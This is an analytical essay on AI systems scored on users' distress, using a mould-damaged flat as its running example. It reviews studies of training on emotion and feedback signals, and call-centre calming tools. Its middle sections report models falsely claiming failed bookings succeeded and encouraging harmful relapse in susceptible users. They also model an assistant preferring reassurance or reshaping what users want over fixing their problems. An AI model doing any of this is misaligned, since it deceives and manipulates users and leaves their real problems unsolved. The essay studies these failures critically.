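# Reducing distress by changing feelings rather than changing circumstances

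## Distress, its causes, and two ways to reduce it

Distress is any unpleasant emotion or mood, such as fear, anger, grief, shame or loneliness. One way to reduce it is to change the circumstances, meaning the facts that the person is upset about. The other is to change the feeling and leave those facts as they are. People do both, for themselves and for each other, and psychologists have studied the difference for decades. It is now a question for chatbot designers too. By 2022, researchers were building chatbots meant to respond to users' emotions and soothe the painful ones, as *Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) describes.

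Suppose a tenant has mould spreading across her bedroom wall. The damp is making her child ill, and the landlord does not answer her emails. She is frightened for the child and angry with the landlord, and she tells this to an AI assistant whose goal is to minimise her distress. (An AI whose goal, reward or score is people's emotional state is an *emotion-targeting AI*.) The assistant can help her get the damp repaired, by drafting a formal complaint or finding the housing inspector, or it can get her to stop minding. Both reduce her distress, but only the repair helps her child's health.

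### A definition of wrong that rests on feelings

Someone might give an AI the goal of reducing distress because they accept a moral definition such as *an act is wrong if it causes undue negative emotion in sentient beings*, that is, in beings that can feel. This is one version of the view that acts should be judged by the experiences they produce, and it isn't attributed to any particular philosopher. It most resembles suffering-minimising ethics, which puts the reduction of suffering first. The word "undue" makes an exception for distress that seems proper, such as a thief's guilt, though philosophers disagree about where to draw the line.

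The definition appeals to people who design machine ethics partly because it is short. It also covers animals, whereas Anderson and Anderson's 2007 description of machine ethics, which *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) quotes, mentions only human users and other machines as those whom a machine's behaviour affects. Distress looks measurable, since people can rate how upset they are and a wristband can record a pulse, while no instrument measures dignity. Finally, the definition is close to the aim of preventing harm, which few would dispute. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) treats preventing harm as a reasonable goal for an ethical machine, though it adds that such a machine would have other goals too.

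The definition only forbids *causing* distress. A designer who wants to improve a score will probably strengthen it to something like "make negative emotion as small as possible", and that goal quickly leads to changing the person. In an informal conversation from April 2022, Johannes, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, defended maximising positive and minimising negative experience. He conceded that he could not see what would be wrong with altering every human brain to make it better at producing well-being, though he would personally prefer a world that altered only the people who wanted it. His anonymous conversation partner thought of *Brave New World*. This one conversation is an example of how the goal leads to changing people, not a guide to what ethicists believe.

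Even as a bare prohibition, the definition has an odd consequence in the damp flat. The landlord does wrong by ignoring the mould, since his neglect frightens the mother and makes the child miserable. But if the assistant gets the mother to stop minding and cough syrup keeps the child comfortable, the neglect no longer upsets anybody, so by the definition it is no longer wrong, although the mould is still there. A defender can fairly reply that future distress counts too and that the child may well suffer for years, but this reply fails if someone calms the family down again later.

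### What distress is about

The odd consequence arises because most emotions are *about* something. In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) distinguishes emotions, which typically have a specific object and prepare the person to do something about it, from moods, which are more diffuse. The tenant's fear concerns her child's health, and her anger concerns the landlord. If she were merely in a low mood, there might be nothing to repair, and a walk would be as good a response as any other.

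Emotions also contain an evaluation of their objects. In *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, Lazarus (1993) calls the process that produces this evaluation *appraisal*. A person weighs what is happening against her goals and beliefs and judges what it means for her well-being. In his theory, each emotion has its own typical story. Anger is the response to a demeaning offence against oneself or one's own, anxiety to an uncertain threat, sadness to an irrevocable loss, and guilt to having broken a moral rule. Such a story can be true or false, and the tenant's is true.

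Some of the evidence that appraisal affects distress comes from experiments in the 1960s, in which Lazarus and his colleagues showed people upsetting films. One film showed ritual operations on Arunta men in Australia, and another was a safety film in which a circular saw hurls a board through a worker. The researchers recorded viewers' heart rate and skin conductance and asked them how stressed they felt. Before the film, some viewers heard a passage denying that the people on screen were hurt, some heard one that encouraged detachment by presenting the film as an interesting anthropological study, and others heard one that dwelt on pain and infection. Although all the groups watched the same injuries, the denial and detachment groups showed markedly less distress than a group that heard no such passage, in both their physical responses and their reports, while the group that heard about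 pain and infection showed more.

Appraisal is therefore how the tenant's fear comes to respond to the mould, and it also allows somebody else to reduce the fear without doing anything about the mould. Curry and Cercas Curry argue that emotions are motives as well as ways of seeing, and that "negative" means only that an emotion hurts, not that it is bad to have. In their example, a boss passes over the deserving candidate because of gender, and anger helps a person recognise the injustice and moves them to write a complaint. Reducing the tenant's fear could likewise weaken her motive to write a complaint about the mould.

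### Two kinds of coping

Psychologists call the two routes *problem-focused coping* and *emotion-focused coping*. *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) defines coping as a person's changing efforts, in thought and action, to manage demands that strain or exceed her resources. Problem-focused coping changes the troubled relation between person and environment that causes the distress, while emotion-focused coping regulates the emotion. If a neighbour's tree drops leaves on your lawn, in Lazarus's example, you can persuade the neighbour to do something about the tree. If your spouse says something demeaning, you can decide that illness or a bad week at work caused the remark, and then you no longer have a reason to be angry.

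Both terms describe what people do about their own troubles, but they can also describe help from others. A *problem-focused response* to someone's distress changes the circumstances that cause it, while an *emotion-focused response* changes the feeling and leaves the circumstances unchanged.

Folkman and colleagues deliberately define problem-focused and emotion-focused coping without judging either as good or bad, and they report that people nearly always use both. Both kinds appeared in over 98% of the stressful encounters that middle-aged adults described in an earlier study, and in an average of 96% of students' accounts of how they coped with an exam. People lean towards problem-focused coping when they think they can change the situation and towards emotion-focused coping when they think they cannot. That seems sensible, since a bereaved person who learns to live with the loss is not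 avoiding a problem she could solve. The findings rest on self-reports, and the samples of adults were narrow (the 1986 study recruited only white married couples from one Californian county, to match the earlier one). They also do not establish that people judge correctly what they can change, and a tenant with an unresponsive landlord, for example, may well underestimate her options.

The "Seeking social support" scale in the 1986 study's questionnaire groups talking to someone who could do something concrete about the problem with accepting sympathy from someone. The grouping makes sense because people who turn to a friend often want both. The tenant is seeking this kind of support when she writes to the assistant, and the assistant determines whether she gets practical help or sympathy.

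### Gross's five families, applied to the flat

Gross divides emotion regulation more finely than this two-way split. In his model, an emotion develops as a person in a situation attends to some aspect of it, gives that aspect a meaning, and responds. People can intervene at five points in this process, and each point corresponds to a family of emotion regulation strategies.

*Situation selection* means approaching or avoiding people, places or things because of how they will make one feel. Gross's example is taking another route to the shop to avoid a neighbour who tells offensive jokes. The assistant might suggest that the tenant spend her evenings at her sister's. Moving out for good, if she can afford it, is also situation selection and may cure the child, but the flat will still be damp and the next family will be exposed to the mould.

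*Situation modification* changes the situation itself, as when someone persuades the neighbours to quieten a loud party. Gross equates this family with problem-focused coping. The repair belongs here because the assistant helps with the complaint, the landlord sends a builder, and the wall dries out.

*Attentional deployment* changes what the person attends to, most obviously through distraction, as when the assistant asks about her holiday plans or recommends a series. *Cognitive change* alters the meaning she gives to what she notices. Its best-studied form is *reappraisal*, which means changing an emotion by thinking about the situation differently, but Gross also includes denial and comparison with people who are worse off. So the assistant might remark that old buildings are always a bit damp, that children cough every winter, or that other families have no flat at all. Some of these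 remarks may be true, but none of them fixes the damp.

*Response modulation* comes last, once the emotion is under way, and acts directly on the body, the feeling or the outward behaviour. Examples include breathing exercises, anti-anxiety drugs, alcohol and keeping a straight face. In the studies Gross reviews, people who held back their expressions felt less pride or amusement but no less sadness or disgust, and their sympathetic nervous systems, which drive the body's stress response, were more active. An assistant that judges the tenant by her tone could therefore think she feels better when she is only being polite.

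Of the five families, only situation modification can repair the flat, but it also includes changes that leave the problem in place. *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, by Archer and Mills, applies the families to people who face racism. Its examples of managing an existing situation include steering a racist co-worker away from the topic of immigration and turning off the news before a report on racist violence. Each changes the situation in the psychologist's sense, but the racism continues. Painting over the mould would also qualify. An instruction to "modify the situation" would therefore not be enough to get the damp fixed, because it doesn't require changing the thing the distress is about.

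### Changing someone else's feelings

Almost all of this research began with people managing their own emotions. Gross restricted "emotion regulation" to one's own emotions in 1998, and he called his earlier, wider usage unfortunate because it mixed potentially quite different motives, goals and processes. The field has since widened the term again. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define it as attempts to influence emotions in ourselves or others. Archer and Mills use the current labels, *intrinsic* regulation for one's own emotions and *extrinsic* regulation for another person's, which is what the assistant does with the tenant.

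Gross's old worry still applies. A tenant who distracts herself for an evening still knows about the mould and can ring the inspector in the morning. If someone else manages her feelings, the person choosing the distraction may no longer be the one who knows about the mould and can act on it. In *The Social Regulation of Emotion*, Reeck, Ames and Ochsner (2016) stress that the regulator has to infer the other person's emotion from her behaviour and the context. The regulator may also want something different from what she wants. Reeck and colleagues suspect that self-serving regulation is common, but much less is known about it because researchers have mostly studied helpers who share the other person's goals, such as parents, spouses and therapists.

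Outside help is useful because strong emotion disrupts the abilities a person needs to regulate it, and a calm friend can supply them. But the way help is given matters. Reeck and colleagues cite research in which customer-service staff made people feel worse by telling them to try to relax. They also cite a study of law students preparing for the bar exam, who benefited most from partners' support that they did not notice, such as housework, advice or a well-timed distraction. Unnoticed support can be touching between spouses, but it is more troubling when the helper's aims are in doubt, because a person who does not notice that someone is managing her feelings has no chance to object.

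Reeck and colleagues describe a cycle in which the regulator identifies the other person's emotion, compares it with the emotion he would like her to have, and, if the gap is large enough, picks a strategy and carries it out. The mould affects that comparison only through its effect on her feelings. A human partner would normally also consider other things, such as the child's health, but an emotion-targeting AI acts only on the gap between her current emotion and the desired one.

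An AI fails in this way when the distress falls, its cause remains, and the AI counts the result as a success. A friend who calms the tenant at midnight and helps her ring the inspector at nine doesn't meet the third condition, and has done nothing wrong, because the friend doesn't regard the job as finished at midnight. Measuring distress can't show whether the job is finished, as a case described by Lazarus illustrates. Students who distance themselves from an exam while waiting for their grades feel better and lose nothing, but those who do so before the exam feel equally relieved, stop preparing, and then do disastrously. Asking people whether they are satisfied may not expose the failure either. Folkman and colleagues point out that someone can judge that an encounter went well even though the problem is unsolved, provided she feels she managed as well as could be expected.

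Curry and Cercas Curry argue that people should be free of negative emotions because they have nothing to be upset about, not because someone has built them an emotional pacifier. An AI scored on how much it reduces distress gets the same credit for soothing the feeling as for fixing its cause, and soothing is usually easier.

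## Why an AI scored on distress may leave the cause alone

Whether soothing really is easier depends on what each route costs and on how long a period the score covers. A small model makes the comparison explicit. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the tenant's distress is

D = s × a × max(0, d − b)

Here *d* is how good she wants the flat to be and *b* is how good she believes it is, in points on one scale. The gap between them upsets her. If she believes the flat is at least as good as she wants, the "max" sets the gap to zero. Her attention *a* is how much she dwells on the gap, and her sensitivity *s* is how strongly she reacts to it. Her belief has two parts,

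b = c + e

where *c* is the true state of the flat and *e* is her error. A positive error means that she thinks the flat is better than it is.

Let d = 10, c = 4, e = 0 and a = s = 1. She sees the flat accurately, and her distress is 6. The assistant can reduce her distress to zero by changing any one of the five quantities.

| Quantity | Change needed | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
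| c, the true state of the flat | 4 to 10 | Get the damp repaired |
| e, her error | 0 to 6 | Convince her that the mould is harmless |
| d, what she wants | 10 to 4 | Persuade her that a damp flat is good enough |
| a, her attention | 1 to 0 | Keep her mind on other things |
| s, her sensitivity | 1 to 0 | Calm her until nothing about the flat upsets her |

Only the first row dries out the wall, but every row ends at D = 0, so the choice depends on how difficult each route is. For an AI, difficulty includes anything that makes a route slow, uncertain or hard to find, such as weeks of waiting for a landlord or the chance that the inspector never comes. Suppose repair has a difficulty of 3 per point and reassurance 0.5 per point. Closing the six-point gap then has a difficulty of 18 by repair and 3 by reassurance. An assistant that is rewarded for low distress and penalized for difficulty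 will reassure her, even if nobody designed it to mislead anyone.

### When repair becomes cheaper

Damp spreads, so the assistant must keep reassuring the tenant. Suppose the unrepaired flat gets worse by 0.5 points per period and only a complete repair stops this. To hold her belief at 10, the assistant must add 0.5 points of error each period, at a cost of 0.25. Its total cost after *n* periods is 3 + 0.25n, which reaches 18, the cost of repair, when n = 60. If a period is a week, repair costs less only after nearly fourteen months. By then the true state of the flat has fallen from 4 to −26, and the tenant's belief is 36 points too high.

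If an assistant is scored only until the end of the conversation or the month, scoring stops well before period 60. Discounting has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind the systems described below, often counts a penalty one period away as only a fraction γ of the same penalty today. Over an unlimited future, the upkeep then adds up to 0.25γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 15 that reassurance saves at the start only if γ is above 60/61, or about 0.984. At a discount of 2% per period (γ = 0.98), reassurance therefore scores better than repair over any length of time.

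Delay makes the repair harder to justify. At period 60 the true gap is 36 points, so repair costs 108 and saves only the upkeep of 0.25 per period, which would take another 432 periods to recover the money. A system that reconsiders every week, looking only at future costs, has less reason to repair each time. If the scale has a floor at zero, the flat stops getting worse after eight periods, the reassurance bill stops rising at 5, and repair never becomes the cheaper option.

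These results depend heavily on how much effort reassurance and repair take. If reassurance takes 1 unit of effort per point instead of 0.5, because the tenant is harder to fool, the break-even point falls from 60 periods to 24. If it takes as much effort as repair, the assistant has no reason to prefer it. Many everyday troubles, such as a forgotten password, are easier to fix than to console someone about, and repair takes less effort when the assistant can file the housing complaint itself. The model therefore predicts neglect where problems are hard to fix and people are easy to calm.

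It also leaves out a good deal. It includes only one person, but the tenant's child coughs whatever she believes. It treats the tenant as passive, although she could ring the inspector herself, and being a little calmer might help her do it. It counts only *c* as a real improvement, which is right for the flat but too strict in general. For example, a woman who wrongly believes that a harmless stain is toxic has a negative *e*, and telling her the truth reduces her distress and is exactly what she needs. Some causes of distress, such as a death, also cannot be repaired.

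### Scoring what people show

So far, D has been treated as something the AI can measure. In practice, the AI has to infer the tenant's distress from her words, voice or face, so what it scores is closer to M = x × D, where *x* is the share of her distress that she shows. Lowering *x* is therefore a sixth way to improve the score. If *x* falls to zero, the score is perfect even though she feels as bad as before.

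An assistant could lower *x* by answering complaints coolly, by being so cheerful that complaining feels rude, or by ending the conversation. The studies Gross reviewed found that people who hide their sadness feel no less of it. So unlike reassurance, which at least makes the tenant feel better, these methods fail even for someone who thinks only feelings matter.

Some evidence comes from a system trained on displays of pleasure rather than distress. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared versions trained with no weight on hearts, a small weight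 and a larger weight, testing each on at least a million prompts from real users.

The larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the average helpfulness score by 16%. The smaller weight raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%. The replies became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart when they close a chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the most strongly optimised version said it turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says that the day is going badly, and the baseline reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that the predictor scores higher drops that question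 and adds that tough times are temporary.

Han and colleagues' results show that training can pick up on a feature that merely accompanies a display of emotion, even with two other rewards in place. They did not measure anyone's distress, so the results do not show that the system silenced unhappy people. But a system that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to learn about the mould.

### Training on a simulated user's mood

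In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated person's mood as the score. The team, at Tencent, had a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chat with users played by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user had a personality, a troubled backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the reply would make the user feel, adjusted an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the user's next message in the resulting mood. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward. The team instructed Qwen to improve a friend's mood or to bring the two of them closer.

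The training worked very well by its own measure. The best version scored 79.2, up from 13.3, on a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user's mood close to its lowest possible level fell from 76% to 9%.

In this set-up, *c* never changes. The scenario fixes the user's troubles before the first message, the conversation ends within ten turns, and the simulated user never tries any of the advice. Advice can earn reward only through how the user feels on hearing it. Good and bad advice therefore earn different rewards only to the extent that the simulator responds to them differently on the spot.

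The trained models shifted towards soothing. On a conversational style scale from −5 (solution) to +5 (empathy), the base model sat well on the solution side, and the best versions ended near +4. The top-scoring version used what the researchers call deep empathy about eight times as often as before. Praise also became more common, while specific advice stayed rare throughout. Wang and colleagues welcome this shift and describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts. They have a point, because hasty advice annoys people. Early in training, replies containing advice lowered the user's emotion score by about 4 points on average. By the end, the best version's advice was raising the score, which suggests better timing.

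The models could still help after training. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the suggestions of every version trained with the standard simulator above those of the base model. The quality of suggestions declined when the researchers switched to a more demanding and reserved simulated user. They think this was probably because most conversations never reached the point where a suggestion would have been welcome.

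It is hard to say how much of the shift comes from the mood score itself, because most of the simulated users were not looking for solutions. Of the 500 training scenarios, 58 had a user whose hidden wish was advice that would help with the difficulty. In 66 the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57 they wanted praise. The instructions for writing the scenarios put the hidden wish ahead of any search for specific advice. A system trained on users who want understanding will learn to offer it. The same method might have produced something more practical if the users had been tenants who wanted their walls dried and who reported back a month later. RLVER shows that a mood score can produce a system that mostly soothes, but not how often it would.

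Two later retests had different results. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mood-score training on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. An automated rater scored the quality of the model's suggestions at 2.31 out of 4 before training and 2.43 after. Three human raters gave a combined score for helpfulness, empathy, relevance and coherence, which rose from 2.3 to 3.0. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that every gain in mood means less practical help. The paper's own method, which also rewards mood but concentrates practice on users whom the model sometimes satisfies and sometimes fails, did better still.

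In one conversation the paper describes in detail, the user is a young illustrator whose partner belittles her work. The model with standard mood-score training echoes her hostility and joins her in criticizing her partner, and her score drops from 40 to 10. The model with the new training responds to her wish for recognition and reframes the quarrel around her effort and her identity as an artist, and her score climbs to 98. The drop shows that a mood score can penalize clumsy agreement. But the second model gets a nearly perfect score even though the partner's behavior hasn't changed.

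*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for RLVER on benchmarks it had not been trained for. Three language models served as judges. On EQBench3, a general test of emotional intelligence, all three scored RLVER about the same as the untrained base model. On EMPA, which follows support over a whole conversation, two of the three scored it below the base model. Some of RLVER's apparent gain in empathy may therefore be skill at pleasing one kind of simulated user.

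Huang and colleagues replace the mood score with a checklist that another model, trained on people's choices between replies, writes for each turn. The checklist weighs understanding, emotional validation and what they call proactive empathy, which is help that strengthens the user's ability to move forward. Proactive empathy can get the most weight when a user asks for concrete help with a practical problem, but it is a minor component overall. When RLVER's training procedure used the new reward, the model shifted from paraphrasing and advice towards reappraisal. Annotators with a background in psychology picked its replies about twice as often as RLVER's. However, judges who read a transcript, like users in mid-conversation, cannot check what happened to the problem afterwards.

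### Training on users' approval

The best-known warning about this kind of training predates RLVER. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations, but it stopped doing so within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

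In one setting a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tend to give a bad rating when the assistant reports the error, so in training the assistant learned to avoid reporting it. It claimed that the booking had gone through, kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by wondering aloud about the weather in New York. In the model's terms, a false "booked" raises *e* and a remark about the weather lowers *d*. The assistant could not raise *c*, since the tool did not work. The experiment therefore shows that when repair is impossible, ratings can push a system away from the honest answer, which would have let the user book elsewhere. It does not show a system passing over a repair it could have made.

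In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, mostly failed to detect the change. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

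Countermeasures helped only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data did stop the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. In both the original and the filtered training, the assistant learned the easiest unblocked way to get a good rating.

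These models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the simulated users were sometimes implausible, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge about one of their settings. In 2025, the heart-emoji study at Meta used real users and a 70-billion-parameter model, and it reported needless goodbyes but did not report lies. However, Meta's researchers also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and they looked mainly at tone and wording, so the two studies don't show whether real people are harder to game or whether the extra rewards prevented worse behavior.

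### Social reward hacking, and people who are easier to satisfy

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to relationships. It defines *social reward hacking* as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that the AI gains short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The paper's examples of such rewards include longer conversations, personal disclosures and good ratings. A low distress score at the end of a chat would also be such a reward.

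In the booking case, the assistant misled a stranger once. A companion that someone talks to every night has more influence over what that person wants and how they judge the companion, since people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. Conventional training treats the user's goals and ratings as fixed and outside the system's influence. Kirk and colleagues argue that in a long relationship both change, partly because of the AI. They add that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then there is no culprit to look for.

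They also describe a basic psychological need for competence, which includes being able to change one's environment, not just tolerate it. An assistant that makes the tenant comfortable with the damp relieves her distress but also removes a chance to use that ability.

Studies of companion chatbots partly support this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that AI built to seek a relationship with the user temporarily improved people's mood, but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health over a month. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained social use was associated with lower well-being, and less in-person contact accounted for most of the association. This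 is a correlation among the minority who answered twice, and unhappy people may turn to chatbots more. Neither study tested an AI trained on a distress score, but they give a reason not to treat a better mood at the end of a conversation as evidence that the person's life has improved.

Kirk and colleagues credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) with a related point, that an AI which nudges people towards preferences that are easier to fulfil is also hacking its reward. The system earns reward when people are satisfied, and people are satisfied when the world matches what they want. Because the system's outputs influence both what happens in the world and what people want, a good enough optimiser will change the wants if that is easier than changing the world.

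In the flat, this means moving *d* from 10 to 4. Unlike reassurance, it leaves the tenant with no false belief. She knows that the wall is black with mould and no longer minds, so nothing she later sees will contradict what the assistant told her, and there may be no upkeep. If lowering *d* costs 1 per point, twice as much as reassurance, the total is 6, against 3 for reassurance at the start. But reassurance with its upkeep passes 6 after twelve periods, and a system that looks further ahead than that will choose to change what she wants, provided she doesn't begin to mind again as the flat gets worse. A longer horizon, which seemed to cure false reassurance, can therefore favour a more lasting change to the person. Changing her preferences also leaves no fixed set of them to judge the result against, which is why formal objectives for such systems are hard to write.

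The third step is the weak one because people's wants are often hard to change. An assistant probably won't talk a mother out of wanting a healthy child, but it may well persuade her that she doesn't need to move this year, or that a fight with the landlord isn't worth the trouble. The remark about the weather in New York was a similarly small nudge.

### The reply that people will complain

A sceptic can answer that a user who still has mould on the wall, or no ticket in the inbox, will come back angry and give a bad rating, and that developers who keep such users unhappy will lose them. This objection has some merit. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. Williams and colleagues likewise expect that users would eventually find out if a chatbot falsely claimed to have made a booking.

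The model can include complaints. Suppose that every ten periods the tenant looks behind the wardrobe, sees the mould and loses all her false confidence. The assistant must then rebuild her error from zero, to 11 points at period 10 and 16 points at period 20. Its total effort is 10.75 after the first discovery and 21 after the second, so repair takes less effort from period 20 instead of period 60. If she also trusts the assistant less after each discovery, reassurance takes more effort and repair becomes the easier option even sooner.

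This works only if the tenant can see the problem, and she can't see spores in the air or an email that the assistant never sent. She must also still want it solved, so complaints offer little protection against changes to *d*. And the complaint has to arrive while the training process can still link it to the reply that caused it. The complaints that best show whether a problem got solved tend to come late, when training can use them least. RLVER's reward is final after ten turns at most. Williams and colleagues tried training over longer stretches of up to ten steps and found it unstable. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, are much harder to predict from a given reply than a heart is.

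Complaints can also lower an assistant's score for the wrong reason. In the booking experiment, the simulated users complained about the error message, so their ratings penalised the assistant for telling them that something had gone wrong. Complaints correct a system when they lower its score for leaving the problem unsolved, which requires someone to check whether the ticket exists or the wall is dry.

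The assistant's incentive to get the damp repaired depends largely on how the score treats the tenant's return. If the score tracks her distress over the whole year, each angry message lowers it, so the assistant has a reason to get the repair done. If the score rewards the drop in distress within each conversation, the assistant earns six points every time she arrives with a distress of 6 and leaves at 0. After a repair, she would have no reason to come back about the damp, and the assistant would earn those six points only once.

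## Calming and distracting people

Two methods in the table, calming and distraction, don't change the tenant's beliefs or wishes. Calming lowers her sensitivity *s*, and distraction lowers her attention *a*. An assistant can use either without misleading her. She can know exactly how far the mould has spread while a breathing exercise calms her or a television series distracts her.

The two effects multiply, so if the assistant halves both quantities, her distress drops from 6 to 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5. Each further point of damp now adds a quarter of a point of distress instead of a whole point, so the gap has to grow from 6 points to 24 before she is as upset as she was at the start. At half a point per period, that takes 36 periods. But both methods wear off once the series ends and her pulse picks up again, so the assistant has to start over the next evening.

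In the real cases below, someone other than the distressed person, usually an employer or a care home, arranges or pays for the calming. That party often has some power over the circumstances too, so readers can compare what it did with what it could have changed.

### A one-minute video between calls

Call-centre agents deal with complaints all day, and many burn out. Cisco (2023) announced software to help them as part of Webex Contact Center, its product for running customer phone lines. The software estimates each agent's stress. When the estimate gets too high, the software gives the agent a break and plays a 60-second video called a Reset, from the company Thrive Global. The videos show landscapes, stretches or gratitude exercises, along with a "breathing bubble" that paces the agent's breath. In Gross's terms, the breathing is response modulation and the scenery is attentional deployment.

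TechSpot lists the software's inputs as customers' survey answers, the time they spent waiting in queues and in the automated phone menu, and the number of times they had called back. A Cisco executive added that an agent's language also reveals stress, because it becomes slightly harsher. Much of this describes the agent's working conditions. A caller who has queued for forty minutes and is ringing for the third time about the same fault is likely to shout, and the software records both the wait and the number of calls. The Reset slows the agent's breathing but doesn't shorten the queue or fix the fault.

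First Horizon, a bank in Memphis, tried a more personal version. The Reset showed its agents photographs they had chosen, including pictures of their families, set to music they had also chosen. In a nine-week test with 30 workers, TechSpot reports, burnout fell by 13%, customer satisfaction rose by 2% and there was a "fourfold improvement" in handling times. In a six-week second test with 160 agents and 14 supervisors, burnout fell by 20%. These figures come from the vendor and its customer, and no independent researchers appear to have checked them. Cisco's announcement gives very similar numbers for an unnamed financial company (a 60-day trial, a fourfold improvement in handling time, and satisfaction up from 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5), so it probably describes the first test.

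A fourfold improvement is hard to take literally, since it would seem to mean that calls took a quarter as long. Mitchell (2024), in *First Horizon Bank Receives Backlash for “Bleak” Tactic*, relays the vendor's more modest claim that handling time rose 40–50% less than it otherwise would have. It is also unclear whether "burnout" means what the agents reported or what the software estimated. The reported results include no comparison with agents who only got a minute off, so the family photographs may have contributed nothing.

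First Horizon's vice president for voice services told the trade paper *American Banker* that the bank was "all in". Gizmodo's *Call Centers Introduce 'Emotion Canceling' AI as a 'Mental Shield' for Workers* reports that the bank said in March 2024 that it was extending the system to all 3,000 of its call-centre operators, though Webex's customer profile, *First Horizon Bank*, lists about 750 agents. That summer the story spread on social media, where people called the montages "bleak" and compared them to an episode of *Black Mirror*. First Horizon then announced that it had not rolled out the system, and told Gizmodo that it had never committed to using it.

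Cisco went on selling the burnout detector and made it generally available in February 2025 (Mitchell, 2025, *Cisco Makes Its AI Assistant Available on the Webex Contact Center*). The software now scores each agent after every call and offers a one-minute break when the score passes a threshold, according to Cisco's help pages, which still list Thrive Reset as an optional integration. An agent can get at most one break every 90 minutes and three per shift, even if the score keeps rising. Cisco reassures employers that the breaks take up no more than three minutes of working time, which is about 0.6% of an eight-hour shift. Cisco's *Enhance wellbeing and engagement with automated wellness breaks* explains that agents can postpone a break, but that the assistant rejects requests for a fourth.

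Cisco suggests also using the same score to adjust staffing, shift schedules and call routing, any of which could lighten an agent's load. The employer therefore chooses whether to use the detector to calm agents or to change their work. But an administrator only has to switch the breaks on, while hiring extra staff requires a budget. Cisco tells employers not to use the scores for appraisals, pay or dismissal, and EU law restricts emotion recognition at work, but supervisors can still see how many breaks each agent has taken.

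Giving an agent a minute off after an abusive call is defensible. The call is already over and nothing she does will undo it, so it is reasonable to treat her leftover agitation. The break also slightly improves her circumstances, because no calls come in during it. The defence is weaker by the ninth such call of the day, because her problem is then the job itself, and three minutes of calm per shift do little to change that.

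### Softening an angry voice

Another approach is to change what the agent hears. SoftBank (2026) describes SoftVoice, which the Japanese telecoms company launched commercially on 2 February 2026 and had earlier called "emotion canceling". The software analyses features of the caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, and makes an aggressive delivery sound calmer as the caller speaks, without changing the words.

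SoftBank reports that in its own tests, processed audio scored more than 30% lower than unprocessed audio on an index of perceived anger. Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) describes what seems to be the same result as a 30% reduction in employees' "mental burdens". That is a much bigger claim, because a voice can sound a third less angry without the listener being a third less distressed, particularly if the words are still insulting.

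There is little published research on the idea, but one small experiment suggests how it might work. Lee, Nam and Lee (2024), in *Supporting Interpersonal Emotion Regulation of Call Center Workers via Customer Voice Modulation*, first interviewed 12 call-centre workers, all women, with six years' experience on average. Most thought automatic volume control was needed, and one complained that high-pitched voices hurt her ears. Another said very low male voices distressed her from the start of a call, which suggests no single adjustment will suit everybody.

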